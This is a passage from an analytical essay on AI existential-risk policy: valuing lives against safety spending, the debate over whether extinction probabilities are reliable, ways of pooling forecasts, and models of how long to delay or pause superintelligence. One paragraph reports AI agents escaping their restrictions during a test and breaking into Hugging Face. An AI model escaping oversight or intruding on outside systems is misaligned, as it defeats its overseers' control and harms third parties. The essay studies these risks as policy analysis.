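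With these figures, he calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

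These results are inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $136,000. In his model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The mismatch arises because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, so it counts ten years of spending as one. With matching units, the main case justifies no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same formula, so their figures are also too high.

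The simpler calculation with $100,000 per person doesn't have this problem, and it also gives the reduction in risk needed to justify any level of spending. Spending 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion a year, would come to $8,600 per American over ten years. At $10 million per life, this is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.086 percentage points.

The figure of $10 million per life may be too high when the risk is extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest heavily in reducing the danger, but doubts that people value avoiding extinction as much as avoiding the same number of separate deaths. As a test, she roughly estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on a programme that lowered the ten-year risk of a devastating asteroid impact by about 12 in a million. For a population of 340 million, that is $0.75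 million per life.

| Yearly spending for ten years | Cost per American | Risk reduction needed at $10 million per life | Risk reduction needed at $0.75 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of GDP ($3 billion) | $86 | 0.0009 points | 0.011 points |
| 0.1% of GDP ($31 billion) | $860 | 0.009 points | 0.11 points |
| 1% of GDP ($310 billion) | $8,600 | 0.086 points | 1.1 points |
| 5% of GDP ($1.6 trillion) | $43,000 | 0.43 points | 5.7 points |

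Someone with a stated estimate of 1 percent should support spending $3 billion a year if they think it would remove about a thousandth of the risk. At Chevalier's lower price, the spending would have to remove about a ninetieth. Both requirements are modest. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million went into reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, far less than $3 billion. Spending has grown since then, but they still put it close to zero percent of GDP.

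The case for spending 1 percent of GDP is less secure. At $10 million per life, the spending would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk to be worth the money. At $0.75 million, removing the entire risk wouldn't be enough, though someone who put the risk at 10 percent would need to remove only about a ninth of it. Chevalier's price per life may be too low. She cites a survey in which 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, so the small asteroid defence budget may reflect how badly people judge tiny probabilities.

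These calculations don't depend on concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They think arguments from the distant future go too far for a democratic government, because they would justify reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

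Growiec and Prettner put a much higher value on safety. At a curvature of 1, they find that people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They assume that consumption grows by 30 percent a year, so people who kept only an eighth of it would reach each level of consumption only about seven years later than they otherwise would. The result is a poor guide to how much people should give up today, when incomes grow far more slowly.

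They also claim that even the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk below 0.01 percent, would justify giving up at least 10 percent of consumption. But their calculation uses a risk of about 2 percent, which assumes that AI has already taken over, and a takeover is very unlikely in the breakdown they use to illustrate LeCun's view. If a life is valued at $10 million, someone who put the overall risk at 0.01 percent shouldn't pay more than $1,000 in total to remove it.

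A 5 percent estimate therefore gives a much clearer answer about safety spending than about whether to build AI. At $10 million per life, spending 0.1 percent of GDP for ten years is worthwhile if it removes 1/600 of that risk. Whether to build AI at a 5 percent risk depends on whether curvature is 1 or 2, and on whether AI will cure diseases or only make people richer. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, building AI is clearly worth the risk if it cures diseases, but narrowly not worth it if it only makes people richer.

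The answer about spending holds only if money can make AI safer without also delaying it. Lashkari notes that most of the measures in one prominent set of proposals would also affect AI development. If a testing requirement costs developers $3 billion and delays new models by a year, the total burden includes the losses from the delay as well as the $3 billion.

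## The view that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy

Jones calculates a safety budget from a 1 percent risk of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI that is good enough for such a calculation. Their objection applies to conditional probabilities too, unlike Yudkowsky's complaint that p(doom) hides what people assume about policy.

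Proponents of this view object when a government restricts people because of an extinction forecast. They don't mind such forecasts as research, or as an aid to a company's own decisions.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of past cases a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. A reference class is harder to find for political events. No country had left the eurozone when Greece seemed about to in 2015, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large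 numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have records of thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less reliable than the asteroid extrapolations, and it can't be used to estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

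That leaves the judgement of forecasters. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter said 12 percent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster and kills everyone by accident.

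The disagreement is large, but it doesn't affect every decision. If each life is valued at $10 million, even a 0.38 percent risk would justify spending 0.1 percent of GDP on safety for ten years, provided the spending reduced that risk by about a forty-fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that 0.38 percent may also be a vast overestimate.

### Can a track record help?

Forecasters who can't explain an estimate can still point to their past successes as a reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and they think AI extinction is just as remote from anything forecasters have practised on.

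They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that it never goes below 1 percent, so it reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. The logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Each forecaster would have to make about 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better on this measure.

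The number is so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck accounts for much of the difference between their scores. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Even fewer would be needed to detect the error of someone who gives 1 percent to events that are really one in a million. If that person's figures were right, three out of 300 independent events would happen on average, and there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did.

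People who exaggerate rare dangers can be identified if they are willing to answer hundreds of questions about rare events. But that test can't show whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, so the comparison with alien landings is the better argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, which may push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

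The argument about penalties is weak. As a footnote in the essay acknowledges, the score rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the average of their range. Someone who thinks 0.1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely to be right should report about 5 percent. That looks high next to 0.1 percent, but it is also the number they should use to make decisions.

### Reasons a government can give

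If a government forbade companies to release AI models that anyone can download and run, it would owe an explanation to the many firms and researchers who would lose something they value. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An expert's feeling that the risk is 10 percent is such a belief, at least until the expert can give reasons for it. A government needs less justification to fund research on defences, because it isn't forbidding anything.

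This objection would hold even if the 10 percent were correct, and it depends less on statistics than the rest of their argument. Its weakness is that allowing AI development can wrong people, as restricting it can. The people who, as Häggström complained, never agreed to the gamble could say that letting AI companies continue also relies on a controversial belief, that the danger is small enough. A government that passes no law is still choosing between these people and those a law would restrict.

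### Does ignorance favour going ahead?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander argued that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, we would have no idea what to expect but would be right to worry.

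Alexander shows how easily people can find a reference class that suits them. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has arisen among our ancestors and replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't conclude that AI is safe. However, they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which requires comparing the risk with restrictions to the risk without them. One of their readers asked how they could be confident in that comparison if forecasts of this kind are so unreliable.

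Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But a person who has no idea whether AI will kill everyone, rule everyone or do neither can't give each outcome 50 percent, because the total would be 150 percent. So a person can't derive a probability of catastrophe from ignorance alone, though ignorance is no reason to expect safety either.

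### Words and hidden numbers

Defenders of forecasting point out that people who avoid numbers have to describe likelihood in words, which others may misunderstand. In one study, 23 NATO officers disagreed widely about what probabilities ordinary phrases for likelihood meant.

Numbers also make contradictions easier to notice than phrases like "very unlikely" do. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also see a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The attack scenario alone then implies a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their whole estimate.

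Forecasters can sometimes do well without close precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and reached 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying it wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February. But those forecasters knew of many earlier invasions and could follow the news for signs of this one, while people forecasting extinction have much less evidence.

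Another reply is that governments that refuse to state a probability still rely on one when they choose a policy. Suppose a government believes that testing duties would remove a tenth of the risk but sacrifice 0.01 percent of V, the value of a good outcome with AI. If it goes by expected value and rejects the duties, it must think the risk is below about 0.1 percent. This inference gives only an upper limit, and it requires knowing what the government believes about testing. A government that thinks testing is useless could reject the duties at any level of risk.

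What people do with their savings is also weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, says that nobody is cashing out their retirement savings because of AI, and takes this as a sign that people are more hopeful than they admit. But someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade still sees a 90 percent chance of avoiding it and perhaps needing a pension, so they should leave most of their savings alone.

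### A range instead of a number

In the theory of imprecise probabilities, a person who can't settle on one probability can hold a range, such as 0.1 to 20 percent, with no view about which part of it is more likely. If one policy has a higher expected value than another at every point in the range, the person should prefer it. If the ranking of the two policies changes within the range, the probabilities don't determine the choice.

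Suppose Hannah has this range for the risk of AI catastrophe under existing laws. She values a good outcome with AI at 100, a world that never builds AI at 90, and a catastrophe at 0. She is considering testing duties that would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size, and delay AI by two days. If a year's delay loses 1 percent of V, two days lose about 0.005 percent.

| Policy | Value if the risk is 0.1% | Value if the risk is 20% | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
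|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 99.900 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| Testing duties | 99.905 | 82.0 | 8.0 |
| Permanent ban | 90.0 | 90.0 | 9.9 |

Testing duties are better than no new rules at both ends of the range. Each policy's value changes linearly with the risk, so testing duties are also better everywhere in between. Hannah can therefore support them without deciding how dangerous AI is. To choose between testing and the ban, she has to decide whether the risk is above 11 percent, because the ban is better above that level and worse below it.

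She could add a rule for such cases. Under maximin, a worst-case rule, she would choose the policy whose lowest value is highest, which is the ban, at 90. Under minimax regret, she would choose the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest, which is testing. Neither rule is obviously the rational one. Maximin also depends entirely on the most alarming estimate that Hannah is unwilling to dismiss. If she lowered the top of her range from 20 to 5 percent, the worst case under testing would be 95.5, and maximin would select testing as well.

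The value lost to testing matters as much as the range. If the duties delayed AI by a month instead of two days, they would lose about 0.08 percent of V and be worthwhile only above a risk of 0.8 percent, so Hannah could no longer be sure they were justified. Her view of life without AI matters too. If she thought it only half as good as a good outcome with AI, the ban would be worse than testing at every point in her range.

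A range also can't account for possibilities that Hannah hasn't thought of. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that governments deciding whether to use AI in public decision-making may not have identified all the consequences, or even all the options. Her point applies at least as strongly to superintelligence, so Hannah's table might be missing a row.

### One survey, four averages

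Someone who thinks a low and a high estimate are equally likely to be right can average them, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. The simple average of 0.1 and 20 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6 percent. The second method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability.

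One calculation from a forum contest produced almost the same pair of numbers. It used a survey in which 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the chance of each of six steps leading to AI that escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. The headline figure was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6 percent, but the simple average was 9.6 percent.

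The mixing of answers also lowered the result. Suppose Ivan gives each of the six steps a 10 percent chance and Julia gives each 99 percent. Ivan's overall estimate is one in a million and Julia's is 94 percent, so their average is 47 percent. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6 percent, because nearly every combination includes some of Ivan's low figures. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together gave higher results:

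| How the answers were combined | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

A decision by expected value should use the simple average of the estimates. If a thousand worlds had a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe and another thousand had a 20 percent risk, about 201 of the 2,000 would end in catastrophe, or about 10 percent. The geometric mean of the odds would give 1.6 percent. That method has done well in some tests of pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, but it is the wrong one for someone who is unsure which of two models of AI is correct.

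Mixing the answers makes sense only if people who are optimistic about one step are no more likely than others to be optimistic about the next. That seems doubtful, and the gap between the rows of the table is some evidence against it. Someone who trusted the 42 people equally should therefore use a figure of about 17 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that there is no reason to trust the 42 people, and that someone with a break-even risk of 5 percent would support or oppose building AI depending on which average was used, a choice few readers would notice.

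### The argument in 2026

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent revived the dispute in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that when someone in Hubinger's position gives such a figure, the public assumes it rests on evidence and expertise. He wanted people at AI companies to explain the dangers without a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thought it distracted from harms AI already causes, such as fraud with fake videos.

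They are right that a percentage can seem more authoritative because of the job of the person who states it. But leaving it out wouldn't necessarily inform people better. If Hubinger had said only that AI might kill everyone, some people would have taken that to mean a chance of one in a million and others one in two. People can still misunderstand a number. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but Shendruk at one point described this as a risk by 2030.

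Narayanan and Kapoor had meanwhile changed their own position. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They called for urgent action to prevent such incidents, and for companies to be liable for what their agents do. They were responding to incidents that had already happened, and gave no probability. Because they had not given numbers earlier, it is hard to say how overconfident they had been.

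In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly. They expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly, limiting how fast society changes. They want resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central, and they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

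### Which policies need no number

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, suggests, for example, that governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies use AI to find weaknesses in their own computer systems. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous biological materials. The essay also supports transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

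Hannah could support most of this list for the same reason she supports testing duties. Hackers and epidemics are dangerous even if superintelligence never arrives, so the measures have benefits at the bottom of her range as well as the top. RAND adds that countries that manage AI's risks well might eventually have a competitive advantage over those that developed advanced AI first.

The authors set a higher standard for measures they call extraordinary. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on superintelligence passed by a legislature would still meet the first condition, and arguably the second. The authors also think stopping the spread of powerful AI would require ever harsher controls, because the techniques are widely known and models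 that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

That last argument is about what a ban would achieve, and it could be right at any level of risk. But some of their other advice relies on a probability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. It also cautiously recommends that governments promote competition and the release of open models, while conceding that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

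Suppose open releases would make a good outcome 0.1 percent better but raise the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth of its current level. They would be worthwhile only if the current risk were below about 2 percent. At the top of Hannah's range they would do more harm than good, so they fail the essay's test. Someone who recommends them anyway must think that the risk is low, that openness hardly increases it, or that the benefits are larger than assumed here.

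The claim that resilience should be central also depends on a judgement about which dangers are likely. Better defences for hospitals are an excellent investment if most of the danger comes from criminals using AI, but they would help much less against a superintelligence that had already escaped human control. Someone who thought such an escape likely would put more of the money into preventing it. They could still support every item on the resilience list and only doubt that the list is enough.

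## How much risk a delay removes

Many people who want a pause would agree with Barnett that a short delay is worth having if it removes a lot of risk, and that a long one is not if it removes little. They disagree with him about which of these delays is achievable, which is the same question of tractability that divided Carla and David.

### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, offers the simplest way to calculate when to build superintelligence from how quickly research can make it safer. In the model, the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity ends up with an aligned superintelligence. Until then, humanity faces a background hazard, which is the yearly chance that it destroys itself in some other way, such as a nuclear war. Waiting prolongs that danger but gives researchers more time to make the superintelligence safer.

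Binder's rule is to wait as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the background hazard takes away. Let q be the risk of catastrophe at launch and r the rate at which safety work lowers it. The time to launch is when

rq/(1 − q) = background hazard.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. In the first year the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent, against a loss of 0.1 percent to the background hazard. After 29 years the risk is just under 1 percent, and another year of delay would gain no more than it lost. Humanity's overall chance of a good outcome is then 96 percent, compared with 80 percent for launching at once.

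If the background hazard were 1 percent a year, the wait would be only about eight years and the risk at launch about 9 percent. A constant hazard, however small, would eventually destroy humanity, so waiting forever is never the best choice in the model. Someone who wants a permanent ban has to reject one of the model's assumptions, for instance by expecting the world to become safer without superintelligence.

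### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the lives of people now alive. In his basic timing model each person has a one in 40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence and a one in 1,400 chance after a successful launch. Waiting therefore costs far more than in Binder's model, where only the death of everyone counts. The best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

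where p0 is the risk of launching today, and m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of dying before and after. If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 5% | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
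| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

The percentages in the column headings are shares of the remaining risk, so a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is 45 percent after one year.

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by a hundredth of its current level each year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If it falls by nine-tenths each year, nearly all the danger is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest delays are justified when progress is between these extremes. Most are shorter than ten years because deaths accumulate while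 each further year of waiting removes less risk.

The 97 percent threshold from Bostrom's simplest model doesn't apply here, because people who can wait have a better option than launching immediately. If the risk is 50 percent and halves every year, launching today gives people an average of 700 more years of life, while waiting 3.9 years gives them about 1,230.

But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live. Real death rates are low for most of life and high at the end, and less than 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. Even with a death rate of 1 percent, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is 8.6 years, not eight months. Some of the entries marked "none" would also become delays of several years.

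With Bostrom's original death rate and his 3 percent discount rate, the delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to zero.

### Fast first, slow later

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Before the first superhuman system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have that system, they can test it, change it and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. He expects it to slow over the next several years as the easier problems run out, until it almost stops.

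On these assumptions, a pause is most valuable just after the system exists and before it is fully deployed. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, people should even speed up the system's development to reach that period sooner. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Someone can therefore oppose a pause today and support an equally long one later. Suppose Laura thinks a year's pause now would lower the risk from 20 to 19.4 percent, while a year spent on the finished system would lower it from 20 to 10 percent. By the delay formula, she should give up at most 0.7 percent of V for the first and 11.1 percent for the second. If a year's delay loses 1 percent of V, she should want only the later pause. She also has to believe that developers will still be willing to stop once the system is finished.

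Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without making anything safer. An exemption for national security could push research into the military. A pause meant to be short could also become permanent, perhaps because the people in charge keep choosing to wait a little longer.

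His list is a reason to use the risk of catastrophe given the pause that governments would actually carry out, which may be much higher than the risk given an ideal pause. He doesn't estimate how likely anything on the list is, so it doesn't show how much higher.

### When waiting adds danger

State hazard is the danger from models that already exist, and it accumulates each month they stay in use. Step hazard is the danger from moving to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch of rock climbed. A slower climber covers the same rock but spends more days high on the mountain.

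During a pause, developers don't step up to more capable models, but the state hazard, which is the ongoing risk from existing models, continues. Suppose today's best model has a 0.1 percent chance per month of causing a catastrophe, and the step to the next model carries a 5 percent risk. If developers wait a year before taking that step and learn nothing that makes it safer, the total risk rises from 5 to 6.1 percent. The delay reduces the total risk only if the year's research lowers the risk of the step below about 3.9 percent.

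Gan calculates this effect for two proposals, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. One would reserve most computing power for customers and safety research, leaving 7.7 percent for making models more capable. It would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would exist for longer before development was complete. The other would forbid companies from using their newest models for AI research and would raise the risk by 16.8 points.

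There is an exception if computing power keeps growing during a pause, because a company can then pass through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. Many people who want a pause think haste is a large part of the danger. If they are right, the rush afterwards could make even an early pause harmful.

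### From 75 percent to 8 percent

Gan's scenario starts when AI can do all the work of software engineers and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the probability that people permanently lose control of AI is 75 percent. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

These inputs are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example", and adds that a system of risk limits might lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and calculates that, to produce such a fall, each month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later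 danger. This monthly rate is the most important number in the scenario, and it is based on one group's guess about a policy.

A regulator in this scenario wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe from the three leading companies together will never exceed about 5 percent a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. A rival would need roughly 12 months to catch up.

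To keep the first promise, researchers must make the final model 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety work. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17 months if all the companies' computing power went into safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months are too few, and no policy can keep both promises.

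Gan's plan for keeping them is to learn first and develop afterwards:

1. For 12 months, a company puts all its computing power into safety research, and its models become no more capable.
2. Computing power quadruples in that year. The company can then repeat the development it would have done at full speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.
3. It spends the other seven-eighths on safety research until the final model is finished, 30 months after the start.

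The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years and receive nothing for the first 30 months. Gan doesn't model the companies' finances, but somebody would have to pay for the chips in the meantime.

If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a cheaper plan would be enough. The company would spend seven and a half months learning, then divide its computing power between development, safety and customers, who would lose 4.1 percent over five years. Better evidence about safety research would therefore save a lot of money, even if it had no effect on the research.

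Some of the benefit requires no delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, while capabilities advance on schedule. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts at 25. Customers lose about two months' worth of services. Someone who thinks delay is very harmful could accept Gan's whole model and support only this measure.

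### How productive is safety research?

Gan's formulas also show what a one-year pause would achieve at different levels of productivity. In the table, development stops at the start of the scenario, safety research continues at its usual level, and development then resumes exactly as before. The highest acceptable costs come from the delay formula.

| Productivity compared with Gan's assumption | Risk after the pause, if 75% without it | Highest acceptable cost, as a share of V | Risk after the pause, if 5% without it | Highest acceptable cost, as a share of V |
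|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 76% | nothing | 5.1% | nothing |
| A quarter | 67% | 25% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Half | 57% | 42% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| The same | 40% | 58% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| Twice | 17% | 70% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

Suppose a year's delay loses 1 percent of V, as it roughly does on a person-affecting view. Someone who puts the risk at 75 percent should support this pause even if safety research is only about 3 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should support the pause only if research is at least about a quarter as productive as Gan assumes. Uncertainty about productivity therefore matters most to people with low estimates of the risk. People with high estimates only need to believe that safety research achieves something and that the pause won't backfire in any of the ways Bostrom lists.

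According to Gan, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. This would be hard to measure because researchers can count the failures they fix in today's models, but they have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate how much each fix lowers the hazard. A method that works on today's models may also fail on stronger ones.

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Amodei argued in September that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they can use.

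AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused some 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Previously, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

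If AI helps safety and capability research equally, researchers may do as much safety work as before between one level of capability and the next. If it helps capability research more, they will do less, and each month of delay may become more valuable. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds three months after publishing the example that Gan uses, so the figures of 18 months and 75 percent may soon be out of date too.

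### Early or late

In Gan's main case, earlier months of delay lower the risk more than later ones. The first month of a pause at the start lowers it from 75 to about 72 percent. What researchers learn in that month makes every later model safer, and waiting is fairly safe because the existing model is still weak. By month 16, an extra month of delay raises the risk, because the existing model is dangerous by then and little development is left for new knowledge to make safer.

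The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, that slowing down matters most late in AI development. It argues that haste is most dangerous then, and that the smarter AI systems available by then can help with alignment and governance. Bostrom's advice to be "slow to berth", meaning to be ready to slow down in the final stages, has a similar basis.

Gan tests this view by changing two assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless by the end, the best start moves to the third month, but the gain is negligible. A late start is clearly better only with both changes. The best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. This three-point difference is small compared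 with the reduction of about 45 points from pausing at all.

Gan and Bostrom also disagree less than it seems, because the first month in Gan's model comes when AI has already taken over software engineering. Most people would consider a pause at that point late. Neither model gives much support to stopping for a year now and then racing through the dangerous part.

### Six weeks, or three days

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), explained that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American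 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

The AI Futures Project estimated how far this would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave a median of two to three days and thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its staff can continue the rest of their research, testing ideas and improving their methods, and the model they start in January can benefit from that work.

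Lifland's group has made similar estimates for other measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers limiting the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
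| A 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% limit on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

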